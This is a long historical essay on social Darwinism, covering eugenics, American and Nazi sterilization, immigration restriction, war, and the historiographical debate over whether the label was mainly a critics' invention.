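Hawkins (2015), in a review of a book on Korea, gave two socialist examples. The German Marxist August Bebel argued in 1879 that the struggle for existence had run through all of history, but that capitalism was its final form. He expected socialism to abolish scarcity and people to adapt to the new conditions. Because he believed in use-inheritance, he thought human nature would change as a result. Alfred Russel Wallace, who had discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, insisted in 1913 that only selection could alter inherited character. He rejected eugenic policies and put his hopes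 in women's choice of husbands. He expected that once women had education, equality and incomes of their own, they would refuse violent and incapable men, who would then leave no children. Bebel and Wallace reached socialism from opposite beliefs about heredity, while Spencer shared Bebel's belief but favoured laissez-faire.

The definition also excludes some people whom critics might expect it to cover. The German historian Heinrich von Treitschke praised war between states in 1896 and wrote that only brave peoples had a future. But Hawkins pointed out that Treitschke did not derive war from population pressure and scorned materialist explanations of it. Treitschke valued war because it led people to sacrifice themselves for their country.

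Hawkins therefore has a good answer to the objection that social Darwinism's followers were too varied for it to have been one doctrine. However, if Wallace shared a world view with advocates of racial conquest, that world view cannot by itself explain why they wanted conquest. The explanation must also include their beliefs about race, the state and the value of human life.

### Poor relief and working hours

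Spencer's case against helping the poor did include selection. In *Social Statics* (1851) he wrote of the unfit that "the whole effort of nature is to get rid of such", and he wanted the state not to relieve their suffering. He published this eight years before Darwin's *Origin*, so he could not have drawn on it.

Paul describes a letter to Heinrich Fick, a law professor at Zurich, in which Darwin expressed a similar worry about labour that he never published. Darwin complained that British trade unions opposed payment by the piece and insisted that good and bad workmen should work the same hours for the same wages. He feared that the exclusion of competition would be "a great evil for the future progress of mankind". He then reflected that temperate and frugal workmen would leave more offspring than drunken ones under any system.

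Hostility to poor relief is much older than either man's work. Parliament had made English relief deliberately harsh in 1834, and charities had tried for centuries to help the deserving without supporting people who could work. *Charles Darwin's The Origin of Species (1859)*, an article in the First World War encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, describes how late-nineteenth-century philanthropists expressed this concern in Darwinian metaphors. In this case, people mostly used the idea of selection to justify an existing policy, and sometimes only to describe it.

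The most quoted link between Spencer and American law is a remark by Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes in 1905. New York had limited bakers to ten hours of work a day and sixty a week, and the Supreme Court struck the law down. The National Constitution Center's *Lochner v. New York* reprints the main passages. Justice Rufus Peckham argued for the majority that the Fourteenth Amendment protects the right to buy and sell labour, and that bakers were as intelligent and capable as other workers and could look after themselves. Holmes wrote in dissent, "The 14th Amendment does not enact Mr. Herbert Spencer's Social Statics."

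This is poor evidence that selection reasoning decided the case. Peckham argued from liberty of contract, not from the idea that the most capable bakers would survive. Holmes had just mentioned the principle that people may do as they like so long as they leave others the same liberty. That is Spencer's moral principle, and people can hold it without any theory of evolution. Holmes objected to judges writing any economic theory into the Constitution, including theories he might agree with.

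Some supporters of labour laws did use selection arguments. Economists founded the American Association for Labor Legislation in December 1905, eight months after the *Lochner* decision, and it campaigned for safer workplaces, shorter hours and minimum wages. Leonard shows in *Mistaking Eugenics for Social Darwinism* that several of its leaders held eugenic views. Henry Farnam, who co-founded and funded it, had warned in 1888 that social improvements "tend to multiply the unfit". Progressive economists argued that the deserving poor could prosper only if the state removed the people they called "unemployable" from the labour force. These economists applied the term to black people, immigrants and people they considered defective in character or intellect, and many also applied it to women, for other reasons.

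Leonard makes a good case that such reasoning helped to motivate some reformers, but there were other reasons to limit hours. Justice John Marshall Harlan, who also dissented in *Lochner*, defended the New York law as a way to protect bakers' health and workers with little bargaining power.

### Eugenics and American sterilization

The case for eugenics depended much more directly on selection. Francis Galton, Darwin's cousin, searched biographical dictionaries in 1865 and found that eminent men were more likely than other people to have eminent male relatives. He concluded that talent is inherited. Family wealth and connections could produce the same pattern. Galton conceded this for some careers, but not for science, literature or law. He also believed that the least able people had the most children. If he was right on both points, average ability would fall with each generation. Galton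 told Darwin that natural selection "seems to me to spoil and not to improve our breed". In 1883 he named his remedy "eugenics".

In 1907 the British socialist Sidney Webb warned that 25% of parents were producing 50% of the next generation, which he called "adverse selection". At that rate, each parent in the prolific quarter has three times as many children as each of the other parents. If children fully resembled their parents, the prolific type would grow from 25% of the population to 50% in one generation and 75% in two. The arithmetic is the same as in the example of the two kinds of workshop. The weak point is Webb's assumption that the conditions of the poor reflected an inferior nature that their children would inherit.

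Eugenicists made the biological claim but rejected the moral claim that whatever wins deserves to win. They thought the wrong people were winning, in the sense of leaving more descendants, and wanted the state to reverse the result.

Galton had proposed no specific measures in 1865, and Darwin considered controlling breeding impractical and morally suspect. Paul gives two reasons why attitudes had changed by about 1900. First, scientists were losing faith in use-inheritance. People who believed in it could expect better schools and housing to improve heredity too, but without it selective breeding seemed the only way to do so. Second, educated people had come to trust state planning and expert administration. In Britain, the army rejected many volunteers for the Boer War, which seemed to confirm that the population was deteriorating.

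Indiana passed the first American sterilization law in 1907. Virginia passed one in March 1924, and officials there chose Carrie Buck, an eighteen-year-old inmate of a state institution, for sterilization. They classified Buck, her mother and her baby daughter as "feeble minded". The Supreme Court upheld the sterilization order in 1927, with only Justice Pierce Butler dissenting.

Holmes (1927), in *Buck v. Bell*, accepted the legislature's and lower court's findings about heredity without examining the evidence. He then compared sterilization with military service, arguing that if the public could ask its best citizens for their lives, it could ask a smaller sacrifice of people who already "sap the strength of the State", to keep incompetence from swamping the nation. He argued that preventing such births was better than waiting to execute the offspring for crime or letting them starve.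 He thought the principle behind compulsory vaccination also covered sterilization, and concluded that "three generations of imbeciles are enough."

Holmes was plainly reasoning about selection here. He feared that a trait would spread through inheritance and unequal reproduction, and proposed surgery as a gentler substitute for the deaths that would otherwise check it. But the opinion also rests on his usual deference to legislatures, which he had shown in *Lochner*. Virginia's legislators also had a financial motive. They wrote in the statute that the state was supporting many people who, once sterilized, could safely leave its institutions and earn their own living.

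By 1940 thirty states had sterilization laws. Paul puts the number of people sterilized in the United States at about 60,000. Teaching American History's *Buck v. Bell* puts it at almost 70,000, including about 20,000 in California, and notes that North Carolina's programme lasted until 1977. Many states copied the wording of Virginia's law after the Court approved it. Sterilization also grew more popular during the Depression because it cost less than confinement. Cost therefore helps to explain how many people the states sterilized, but the laws' purpose and choice of targets came from selection reasoning. Sterilization is the clearest case among American policies of harm that the doctrine helped to cause.

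### Progressives, socialists and the 1924 Immigration Act

Webb was one of many supporters of eugenics on the left. Leonard also names the statistician Karl Pearson and the playwright George Bernard Shaw, both socialists, and the birth control campaigner Margaret Sanger, who had begun as a radical anarchist. The economist Irving Fisher helped found the American Eugenics Society and was also president of the Association for Labor Legislation. Louis Brandeis, who had defended limits on working hours as a lawyer, joined Holmes's opinion in *Buck v. Bell*.

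Leonard argues that a common faith in expertise and state action drew such people to both eugenics and labour reform. Sweden, a model of social democracy, sterilized more than 60,000 people between 1941 and 1975, over 90% of them women. This was about the same as the American total, in a population roughly a twentieth the size. The strongest opposition came from the Catholic Church and, in Britain, from the Labour Party, which feared its own members would be the targets.

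These facts count against part of Hofstadter's story. He treated reformers mainly as the critics who defeated Darwinian individualism, but many of them made selection arguments of their own. Leonard criticizes historians for treating eugenics as a continuation of laissez-faire social Darwinism when eugenicists rejected laissez-faire. Hawkins's definition fits them better because it does not tie the doctrine to any view about the role of the state. Support from conservatives, liberals and socialists also made eugenics more dangerous, because it left few organized opponents outside the churches.

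Many of the same people wanted to restrict immigration. The Immigration Act of 1924 set each country's annual quota at 2% of the number of its natives living in the United States in 1890, before most immigrants from southern and eastern Europe had arrived. It reduced immigration from Russia, Poland, the Balkans and Italy to very low levels. Supporters argued that the newcomers were biologically inferior and multiplying fast, and Fisher advocated racial quotas. Calvin Coolidge, who signed the act as president, had written in 1921 that "certain divergent people will not mix or blend".

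The argument about fast-multiplying newcomers does use selection, but Coolidge's remark is about racial mixture, not about which group leaves more descendants. Congress had already restricted immigration on racial grounds in 1882, when it barred Chinese labourers, a year before Galton coined the word "eugenics". Fear of competition for jobs and dislike of foreigners could probably have produced some restriction in the 1920s without eugenics. Eugenics most likely strengthened the case for the act and made its ethnic ranking look scientific, but it was probably not the main reason for the act.

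### Empire and war

In October 1859, shortly before the *Origin* appeared, the geologist Charles Lyell asked Darwin how natural causes alone could have raised intelligence to the human level. Darwin replied that more intelligent individuals leave more offspring, and that he could see this process at work among human races, "the less intellectual races being exterminated". Radick (2019) cites this exchange in *Darwinism and Social Darwinism* to show that Darwin drew no line between biological and social questions. In Radick's view, one cannot treat social Darwinism as something others later added to a purely biological theory.

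Darwin hated slavery, and the cruelty of European settlers shocked him. He was not recommending extermination, but he believed that conquest was inevitable and its results beneficial. Wallace wrote in 1864 that native peoples would disappear as Europeans advanced, just as European weeds were overrunning the native plants of North America and Australia. The comparison makes killing, dispossession and disease look like one natural process for which nobody is responsible.

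Darwin's theory of natural selection gave later imperialists a justification for conquest, and it may also have discouraged attempts to protect peoples whose extinction seemed certain. It cannot have started European conquest, which was already more than three centuries old when he published On the Origin of Species in 1859. He had written in 1845 that native peoples seemed to die wherever Europeans met them.

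People in weak nations also used these ideas. The historian Vladimir Tikhonov found that social Darwinism united nearly all of Korea's modernizing intellectuals between about 1900 and the 1920s. They believed that strong nations eliminated weak ones and that Korea was close to elimination, and they called for schools, science, capitalism and military training. Hawkins praised this research but doubted that all of it concerned social Darwinism, since patriotism, honour and duty to the state do not require a theory of selection.

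His doubt applies equally to German military writing. The anthropologist Otto Ammon called war "a blessing for humanity" in 1895 because it measured the strength of nations against one another. General Friedrich von Bernhardi defended the "biological necessity of war" in *Germany and the Next War*, which appeared in English in 1912. Both men used selection to argue for war, but Bernhardi had already retired from the army, and their books do not show that the ministers and generals who took Germany to war in 1914 acted for biological reasons. Treitschke had been similarly enthusiastic about war without appealing to biology.

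An essay competition gives some idea of what educated Germans thought evolution implied. In 1900 the arms manufacturer Friedrich Alfred Krupp offered 10,000 marks for the best essay on what evolutionary theory could teach about domestic politics and legislation. Sixty people entered, forty-four of them from Germany. Paul reports that most argued for state intervention in both the economy and human breeding. A few wrote as socialists, and only one as a classical liberal. Krupp was hostile to socialism, so the entrants had a reason to avoid it, but he had not asked them to write about breeding.

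Vernon Kellogg, an American biologist, heard the military argument from German officers while working for a neutral relief commission at the German army's headquarters in France and Belgium. In *Headquarters Nights* (1917), he reported that these officers considered ruthless struggle between human groups a natural law. They believed that the struggle must go on, and also that it should, for the salvation of the species. This is a clear example of people moving from a claim about selection to approval of its results.

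Kellogg's book is good evidence that some officers talked this way, but weaker evidence of what caused the war. The officers were defending a war they were already fighting, and Kellogg published his account in the year the United States entered the war against Germany.

Opponents of war also used Darwin. In the second edition of the *Descent*, he criticized conscription for keeping healthy men from marrying in their prime, and war for exposing them to early death. David Starr Jordan, the president of Stanford University, used evolutionary arguments against war in the 1910s. The deaths of so many fit young men in the First World War persuaded many British Darwinians that war weakened a population, while in Germany the conflict strengthened the belief that war preserved the fittest. The theory alone could not settle which view was right, because the answer depends on whether one considers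 selection between nations or among the men of one nation.

### Nazi Germany

The Nazi government passed its Law for the Prevention of Genetically Diseased Offspring in 1933, soon after Hitler came to power. The law covered a wide range of supposedly hereditary conditions and applied to people living at home as well as to inmates of institutions. According to Paul, doctors sterilized about 400,000 people under it. Dickens's encyclopedia article *Social Darwinism* gives a figure of at least 375,000. Germany had about half the population of the United States, yet it sterilized roughly six times as many people in twelve years as American states did in seventy.

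The government went much further than sterilization. It banned marriages between Jews and other Germans and encouraged women it considered racially pure to have children by SS officers. Under the Aktion T-4 programme and its successors, staff killed up to 200,000 disabled people in institutions by gas, starvation and lethal injection. Courts began to impose the death penalty for many minor offences, on the grounds that war killed the best men at the front while criminals survived in prison, so the state had to restore the balance.

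Selection reasoning plainly drove this change in criminal punishment, which makes little sense without it. It also drove the sterilization law, which had the same rationale as the American laws. Both selection reasoning and a crude calculation of cost drove the killing of disabled people. Officials called the victims "useless eaters", a phrase about food and money rather than heredity.

Historians disagree about how much of this to trace back to Darwin. Daniel Gasman argued in 1971 for a direct line from Darwin to Hitler through the zoologist Ernst Haeckel, Germany's leading popularizer of evolution. Haeckel complained in the 1860s that medicine kept diseased people alive to pass on their afflictions, and he later supported nationalism, imperialism and Germany's entry into the First World War. Richard Weikart also argued for a strong connection in *From Darwin to Hitler* (2004).

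Paul rejects a direct line from Darwinism to Nazism. In the 1860s and 1870s Darwin's main enthusiasts in Germany were socialists and liberals, who used his theory against the Church and the aristocracy. Haeckel then favoured intellectual freedom and an end to inherited privilege, and he founded a pacifist league. The theory still had such progressive associations in 1935 that the Nazis ordered libraries to remove the works of nearly all its popularizers, including Haeckel's. People in many countries read the same theory, but Germany was the only one where a wide public took it to justify exterminating the unfit. Paul attributes this to Germany's circumstances, especially defeat in 1918 and the economic crisis that followed, when the cost of caring for disabled people became an obsession.

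O'Connell and Ruse add in *Social Darwinism* (2021) that Hitler was "hardly a regular Social Darwinian" because he did not believe in evolution. This is a strong objection to calling him a follower of Darwin. Someone who denies that selection produces new species also lacks one of the five beliefs by which Hawkins defines social Darwinism. But Hitler's disbelief in evolution does not show that selection reasoning was unimportant to Nazi policy. A stockbreeder can select animals for generations without believing that species share an ancestor, and a government can apply the same method to people. The purge of 1935 does not show it either, since the sterilization law stayed in force.

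The Nazis' debt to social Darwinism is weakest in the murder of Europe's Jews. Hatred of Jews was many centuries older than Darwin's theory. The Nazis persecuted Jews for their ancestry, whatever their health or ability, and saw them as powerful enemies to be feared, not only as weak competitors. Nazi writers described this persecution as a struggle between races, but they had other reasons for it. The killing of disabled people in Aktion T-4 nevertheless prepared the way, because staff who had learned to use gas there went on to run extermination camps in occupied Poland.

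## The view that social Darwinism was largely a label made by its critics

Revisionist historians argue that later critics applied the label "social Darwinism" to people who had disagreed about almost everything. The American historian Robert Bannister made this case in a 1979 book, and the economists Thomas Leonard and Geoffrey Hodgson have since extended it. The revisionists accept that American states sterilized people and that German officers praised war in Darwinian language, but they deny that a single doctrine linked these things to each other and to laissez-faire.

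The revisionists claim that hardly anyone used the term "social Darwinism" before the 1940s and that few people in the past used Darwin to defend free markets. The first claim is much easier to check.

### Businessmen and William Graham Sumner

Hofstadter wrote that successful American businessmen took up Darwinian language almost by instinct. In 1959, Irvin Wyllie looked for evidence of such businessmen and found very few. Leonard (2009), in *Origins of the myth of social Darwinism*, explains that opponents of reform usually appealed to religion, the common good or stories of poor boys who grew rich. Hofstadter himself noticed that leading free-market economists of the period showed no trace of Darwin. He suggested they did not need him because economics had its own doctrine of selection. Leonard objects that this assumes what Hofstadter had to show.

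Bannister argued that most of the evidence for a ruthless Darwinian capitalism comes from people attacking it. In a 2006 essay, *Social Darwinism*, he gave Sumner as an example. In 1878 Sumner criticized socialists in a magazine article that relied on the ratio of population to resources. At about the same time, the labour activist Phillips Thompson dedicated a poem to him in which a tramp quotes Spencer and Darwin while robbing a political economist. Sumner, who according to Bannister knew little about Darwin at that point, replied in similar language, saying that people had not made the law of the survival of the fittest and could not repeal it, and that by interfering they could only "produce the survival of the unfittest". He defended these remarks for several years and then stopped using such phrases, but the remarks became his most quoted sentences.

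This story explains how Sumner came to use the phrase, but it does not clear him entirely, because he used it against reformers in print and in at least one speech. His critics did exaggerate how much of his thought depended on it.

Bannister once described Darwinian language about society as fairly rare, but he corrected himself after searching digitized magazines and newspapers and finding thousands of examples between 1870 and 1900. Writers applied "survival of the fittest" to opera sets, yoga techniques and Spanish women's head-dresses, and in 1878 a Buffalo doctor used it to advertise a family medicine. In articles about industry, the "fittest" were usually the firms with better machines or organization. Bannister therefore kept his conclusion that these phrases do not amount to a Darwinian defence of predatory business.

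That seems right about the medicine but less so about Andrew Carnegie, the steel magnate. In his 1889 essay "Wealth", Carnegie argued that competition, though sometimes hard on the individual, was best for the race because it ensured the survival of the fittest. Bannister points out that he went on to recommend higher inheritance taxes and large-scale philanthropy, but Carnegie was still arguing that the result of competition was good because selection had produced it.

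Bannister proposes a stricter test, by which a social theory is Darwinian only if it concerns who leaves more offspring, not who makes more money or wins more wars. He found relatively few articles from the late nineteenth century that meet it. These were mostly about whether medicine and sanitation allowed the unfit to pass on their weaknesses, and those who wrote them typically wanted more government control, not less. So the revisionists have good evidence that strictly Darwinian arguments for laissez-faire were uncommon.

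### Reformers who relied on biology

Leonard's explanation of how the label became attached to free markets begins with two opinions Hofstadter held in the early 1940s. Hofstadter preferred state planning to laissez-faire and thought biology had no place in social science, as did many liberals of his generation. But the reformers of about 1890 to 1920, whom he admired for opposing laissez-faire, had often used biological arguments against it.

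Leonard describes Hofstadter's book as the work of "two Hofstadters". One condemned Spencer and Sumner as social Darwinists and praised the reformers who defeated them. The other recorded that some of these reformers supported eugenics, racism or imperialism, and called their outlook "Darwinian collectivism".

Hofstadter gave Lester Ward a whole chapter as the great critic of Spencer and Sumner, but some of Ward's views don't fit that portrayal. Ward told the Biological Society of Washington in 1891 that "rigid selection" should remove the wholly unworthy from future generations, and in 1903 he called war "the chief and leading condition of human progress", although he criticized eugenics in 1913. The sociologist Edward Ross, who coined the phrase "race suicide", feared that immigrants would outbreed Anglo-Saxon Americans. Hofstadter wrote that men like Ross refused to regard the poor as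 unfit, but four pages later he acknowledged that the eugenicists' data had convinced Ross.

Some economists explicitly linked the minimum wage to eugenics. In 1910 Royal Meeker, later the US commissioner of labour statistics, preferred a minimum wage to wage subsidies, even if the least efficient workers lost their jobs. He argued that the state could then support these workers and prevent them from having children, whereas a subsidy would help them have more. Henry Seager of Columbia University argued in 1913 that some people would be unable to earn the minimum wage even after training. He wanted society to use isolation or sterilization to cut off "lines of heredity" he considered undesirable.

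Readers remembered Hofstadter's criticism of biological arguments for laissez-faire but forgot that he had also described reformers who used biology to support their own causes. Leonard searched JSTOR, a digital archive of academic journals, for terms used from 1944 to June 2007. "Darwinian collectivism", "Darwinian individualism" and close variants appeared 14 times, eight of them in reviews of Hofstadter's book. "Social Darwinism" and its variants appeared in 4,236 articles and reviews, a third of which also mentioned Spencer or Sumner. In 2007 the *New York Times* corrected an article that had listed Spencer among those who used evolution to justify imperialism, although he had opposed imperialism.

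Leonard makes a convincing case that historians applied the label selectively, but his evidence does not suggest that the doctrine was imaginary. Meeker and Seager based a policy on claims about heredity and unequal reproduction, which is what historians such as Hawkins mean by social Darwinism. If anything, Leonard shows that the wrong people were blamed for this reasoning and that it was more widespread than Hofstadter's readers supposed.

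### The word before 1932

The earliest known use of the term in an academic journal was in 1877, when Joseph Fisher, writing about landholding in Ireland, accused the legal historian Henry Maine of social Darwinism. Hodgson cannot tell what Fisher meant by it.

Émile Gautier's 1880 pamphlet, *Social Darwinism*, grew out of weekly talks he gave to a small socialist study circle in Paris, most of whose members were manual workers. Gautier accepted Darwin's theory and thought it applied to humans as living beings, but he objected to people who used it to present poverty as a law of nature. He argued that human intelligence increasingly changes how the struggle for existence works, and that most advantages and disadvantages now come from society rather than nature. He concluded that people can remake society because they made it.

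In the first well-known work with "social Darwinism" in its title, Gautier answered an argument that a leading biologist had actually made. He quoted at length from Ernst Haeckel, who had written that Darwinism showed equality to be impossible, that its political tendency could only be aristocratic, and that sensible politicians should use it as an antidote to socialism.

Gautier may not have meant the phrase as an insult. Hodgson treats him as a critic who used it against defenders of capitalism. But Shawn Wilbur, who translated the pamphlet, observes that Gautier thought a real social Darwinism would support socialism, so the title may refer to his own position as much as to his opponents'. According to Hodgson, the French sociologist Gabriel Tarde was one of the few academics to use the term approvingly, which he did in 1884.

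The term "social Darwinism" spread from France to Italy and reached American journals in the 1890s, mainly through reviews of work by the Italian socialist economist Achille Loria. In an 1895 book, Loria attacked writers who applied natural selection to social questions. The Harvard economist Frank Taussig praised his chapter on social Darwinism, and other reviewers approved of the book.

American sociologists still did not agree on what the term meant. When Colin Wells gave a paper called "Social Darwinism" to the American Sociological Society in 1906, Ward had prepared to discuss struggles between races, but the paper was about eugenics. In his published reply, Ward explained that European scholars used the term for economic struggle and race struggle. In a separate 1907 article, he wrote that he had never seen anyone appeal to a distinctively Darwinian principle in discussions of social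 Darwinism.

War then became the main subject. In *La critique du darwinisme social*, the Russian-born pacifist Jacques Novicow (1910) blamed the doctrine for imperialism and war, but acknowledged that Darwin's own views were different. His book prompted a burst of references in English-language journals. During the First World War, Nasmyth (1916) criticized Darwinian justifications of war in *Social progress and the Darwinian theory*, and reviewers were sympathetic.

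The American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry went further in 1918, arguing that people had used ideas of racial superiority and natural conflict to justify the war. He attacked all association between biology and the social sciences, as Hofstadter later did.

### Parsons, Stern and Rogin

In 1932 Talcott Parsons, who became the most influential American sociologist of the century, gave the label the broad definition quoted earlier, which covers any use of variation and selection to explain social evolution. He did so in passing, in an article about the economist Alfred Marshall, and named nobody who held the view. He wrote that Marshall rejected social Darwinism, but Hodgson finds no such rejection in Marshall's work and notes that Marshall greatly admired Spencer.

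Hodgson considers Parsons's article crucial. Earlier critics had mostly objected to how people used Darwin's ideas, for example to defend war. Parsons's definition of social Darwinism also covered purely analytical work, such as Veblen's work on the natural selection of institutions. Hodgson believes that Parsons wanted to rebuild sociology without biology and had no political motive.

Keller had defined the term just as broadly before Parsons did. Hodgson mentions in a note that Keller used it in 1915 for attempts to extend Darwinian evolution into the social sciences, and named Bagehot, Kidd and the philosopher David Ritchie as pioneers. Unlike Parsons, who wanted to end these attempts, Keller wanted to improve on them. Later scholars who used the broad definition may have taken it from Parsons or simply read the two words literally, as Keller seems to have done.

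The term's association with Spencer and Sumner also dates from the 1930s, at least in English. Hodgson's earliest example for Sumner is a 1933 encyclopaedia entry by Bernhard Stern, who later helped found the Marxist journal *Science and Society*. Hodgson's earliest example for Spencer is a 1937 book review, in which the economist Leo Rogin reported the Soviet sociologist B. I. Smoulevitch's opinion that social Darwinism had played an important part in Spencer's thinking.

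These dates show that English-speaking academics did not regard Spencer and Sumner as the leaders of something called social Darwinism in their lifetimes, but they do not show that the connection was new. Hodgson acknowledges that some Continental critics after 1880 linked social Darwinism with individualistic competition and criticized Spencer on the same grounds. Stern and Rogin may therefore have brought into English an association that some French readers would have recognized fifty years earlier.

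Hofstadter called Sumner a social Darwinist in the title of a 1941 article and published his book in 1944. By then writers were applying the label very loosely. In 1942, for example, Joseph Gittler listed Novicow among the social Darwinists, though Novicow was one of social Darwinism's best-known critics.

### Counting the word

In 2002 Hodgson searched JSTOR for "social Darwinism" and "social Darwinist" in articles and reviews, almost all of them in English. In 2023 he searched again, adding "social Darwinian" and covering English, French, German and Italian. Because the archive had grown, he could search about 3.3 million relevant items from 1880 to 1989, up from about 500,000. He counted an item as relevant if it contained "human", "social" or any word beginning with "societ" or "econom".

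| Search | Period | Items using the term | Items searched | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hodgson, 2002 | Before 1930 | 21 | Over 77,000 | About 0.03% |
| Hodgson, 2023 | 1877–1939 | 126 | About 790,000, judging by the share | 0.016% |
| Leonard, 2007 | 1916–1943 | 49 | Over 216,000 | About 0.02% |
| Leonard, 2007 | 1944–May 2007 | 4,258 | About 2.5 million | About 0.17% |

Only 37% of the 126 items were in English, and many of those were reviews of French or Italian books. The number of items in the other three languages peaked at 23 in the first decade of the twentieth century and then declined. English items numbered 16 in the 1920s and 14 in the 1930s. Hodgson concludes that the topic was close to dying out when Parsons revived it.

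The 2002 search found only one explicit advocate of social Darwinism, Wells, and even he said he did not mean the doctrines Darwin had chiefly emphasized. The larger search confirmed that nearly everyone who used the term used it to criticize something.

The percentages are less dramatic than they look, because Hodgson's definition of relevance is so broad that an article on crop yields would qualify if it mentioned human food, and almost any specialized term would be rare in such a collection. Even after 1944, when everyone agrees the term was popular, it appeared in fewer than one in 500 of the items that Leonard searched. Hodgson gives a more useful comparison from the 2002 search. Up to 1914, nine articles and reviews used "social Darwinism" or "social Darwinist", while 2,458 mentioned Darwin and at least 887 mentioned Herbert Spencer. Academics therefore discussed both men often but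 rarely used the label.

In Leonard's figures, the term's share of all items rose about eightfold after 1944, so its growth was not just a result of there being more journals. Hofstadter's book was a large part of the reason. Hodgson found that almost a quarter of the articles and reviews that used the term between 1944 and 1969 mentioned the book. It sold about 200,000 copies between 1955 and 1992.

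Newspapers took up the term more slowly. Bannister found four uses of it in the *New York Times* before 1940 and 75 in the 1980s. Walter Mondale opened his presidential campaign in 1983 by saying that he believed in "social decency, not social Darwinism", and the Democrats put the contrast into their 1984 platform. Both were attacking Ronald Reagan. One columnist called Reagan a "spontaneous" social Darwinist, tacitly conceding that he probably had not got his policies from Darwin.

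### Searching for a word or for an idea

A doctrine can exist before it has a name, so counting uses of the term does not show how common the ideas were. Holmes's opinion in *Buck v. Bell* uses heredity and unequal reproduction to justify compulsory sterilization, but it does not contain the words "social Darwinism", so Hodgson's search would miss it. A journal search also misses most of what politicians, officers and clergymen said to each other. Leonard acknowledges that something may have existed even if the label for it is anachronistic, and Hodgson grants that individualist, racist and imperialist ideas were common in universities and elsewhere.

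Hodgson considers both kinds of search legitimate but thinks that looking only for an idea is risky. A historian who decides in advance that social Darwinism means, say, nationalism and racism will find nationalists and racists and call them social Darwinists. Another historian could start from a different definition and find different people, and the method offers no way to decide who is right.

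Hodgson compares this with the history of liberalism. Twentieth-century defenders of free markets such as Friedrich Hayek described a "classical liberal" and then found earlier thinkers who fit the description. The historian Helena Rosenblatt instead studied people who had called themselves liberals. She found that they stressed duties as well as rights, and that most nineteenth-century liberals did not object to government intervention.

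The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because Rosenblatt could study what liberals said about themselves, while almost nobody claimed to be a social Darwinist. Counting uses of the term mostly shows what critics disliked, and their descriptions of their opponents may or may not be accurate.

Hodgson does not follow the stricter method himself either. He calls some American scientists of the 1890s racist, although "racism" became a common word only in the 1930s. He is right, because they explicitly ranked some races as inferior. He also groups Bagehot, Ritchie and Veblen together because they all applied Darwin's principles to institutions, although they never formed a named school. If historians can identify this tradition by its reasoning, they can identify social Darwinism the same way, as long as they state the test and apply it evenly.

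Hodgson's better objection to Hawkins is that Hawkins applied his test unevenly. Hawkins distanced Kropotkin from social Darwinism by denying that Kropotkin derived mutual aid from natural selection. Yet Kropotkin wrote that he was only developing ideas from *The Descent of Man*, and that natural selection favours ways of avoiding competition. Hodgson suspects that Hawkins spared Kropotkin because Kropotkin was on the left. Hawkins also left out Veblen and Keller, whose work would have forced him to consider selection among customs separately from selection among people.

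Some British historians make the opposite mistake. According to Bannister, they think Darwinism was so bound up with Victorian capitalism and empire that there is no need to look for references to Darwin. They found social Darwinism in remarks about heredity, or even about development in general. Used this broadly, the term would apply to so much of nineteenth-century thought that it would explain very little of it.

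### Depression politics and Soviet sympathies

Hodgson has changed his mind about why the label spread. In 2004 he attributed its spread mainly to the Second World War, when scholars wanted to discredit Nazi ideas about race. By 2024 he gave a larger role to the Great Depression, which turned many American intellectuals against capitalism and drew them to the Soviet Union. Critics had used the term mainly against militarism, but they could now use it against free markets too.

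The evidence about individuals is good. Stern visited the Soviet Union in 1932 and 1937, supported its government and joined the American Communist Party. Rogin sympathized with the Soviet system. Hofstadter joined the party in 1938 and left in 1939 over the pact between Hitler and Stalin, but that year he still wrote, "I hate capitalism and everything that goes with it." In 1940 he said that studying social Darwinism helped explain the gap between America's official individualism and what people had seen during the Depression.

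Hodgson adds that a Soviet philosophical dictionary of 1940 described social Darwinism as a doctrine used to justify capitalism, imperialism and racism. Across JSTOR, only 17 articles and reviews used the term from 1940 to 1942, four of them in *Science and Society*. He asks whether the Soviet authorities partly orchestrated the campaign through American sympathizers, but finds "no clear evidence" of this so far.

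There is some evidence against a coordinated campaign. When Stern attacked an American anthropologist for "social-Darwinian utterances" in 1941, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, himself a Communist sympathizer, was among those who argued with him in the same journal. Participants in a coordinated campaign would probably have avoided such a public quarrel. Four articles are also too few to explain much.

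The Depression is a more plausible cause, since it accounts for Hofstadter's choice of targets without any direction from Moscow. But the war still helps explain the timing. In the 2002 search, items using the term rose from at most three a year before 1943 to five in 1943, 12 in 1944 and 16 in 1945, so the rise began before Hofstadter's book came out. Several wartime items discussed William McGovern's *From Luther to Hitler* (1941), which traced Nazi ideas partly to social Darwinism, whereas Hofstadter's index does not mention Hitler or Nazism.

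The critics' politics cannot settle whether they were right. Hodgson himself insists that a scholar's political views have no bearing on whether an explanation is true. He says this in defence of Darwinian social scientists, but it applies equally to Stern and Hofstadter. Anyone who reads Spencer and Sumner can see that the two critics were wrong to treat them as mainly Darwinian thinkers, regardless of who belonged to the Communist Party.

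Hodgson also has an interest in the outcome. He is a leading advocate of Darwinian social science, wrote a book on it with Thorbjørn Knudsen, and believes the label has held the subject back. He repeated his case against the label in a 2025 magazine article, *Social Darwinism*. His interest is a reason for caution about his account of other people's motives, but not about his counts, which anyone with access to JSTOR can repeat. Leonard ran his own searches and found the same pattern, with very few uses of the term before 1944 and thousands afterwards.

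## The view that selection cannot explain society, whatever its politics

Not everyone who rejected selection was on the left. Hodgson quotes the conservative Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter, who thought that for economists "no appeal to biology would be of the slightest use". Many anthropologists and sociologists agreed with him, and gave reasons that did not depend on the politics of Darwinians.

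Some of their arguments attacked stage theories, which hold that all peoples pass through the same stages from savagery to civilization. Others attacked the use of heredity to explain why societies differ. Both ideas could be false and the institutional claim, that customs or organizations survive or spread at different rates, could still be true.

### Boas and the single ladder

Franz Boas, a German-born anthropologist at Columbia University, trained many of the first professional anthropologists in the United States. When he began to write, stage theorists took similar masks, totems or clans among peoples who had never met as evidence that the human mind develops through the same stages everywhere. They then arranged the world's customs in order of development.

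Boas, in *The Limitations of the Comparative Method of Anthropology* (1896), replied that this reasoning assumes what it has to prove, that the same custom always has the same cause. Some peoples wear masks so that the spirit of a disease will not recognize them. Others wear them to frighten spirits away, to commemorate the dead or to act out myths. Geometric patterns likewise began in some places as pictures that artists simplified, and elsewhere as by-products of a technique or as symbols. Boas granted that paternal families had often developed from maternal ones, but argued that it did not follow that all of them had.

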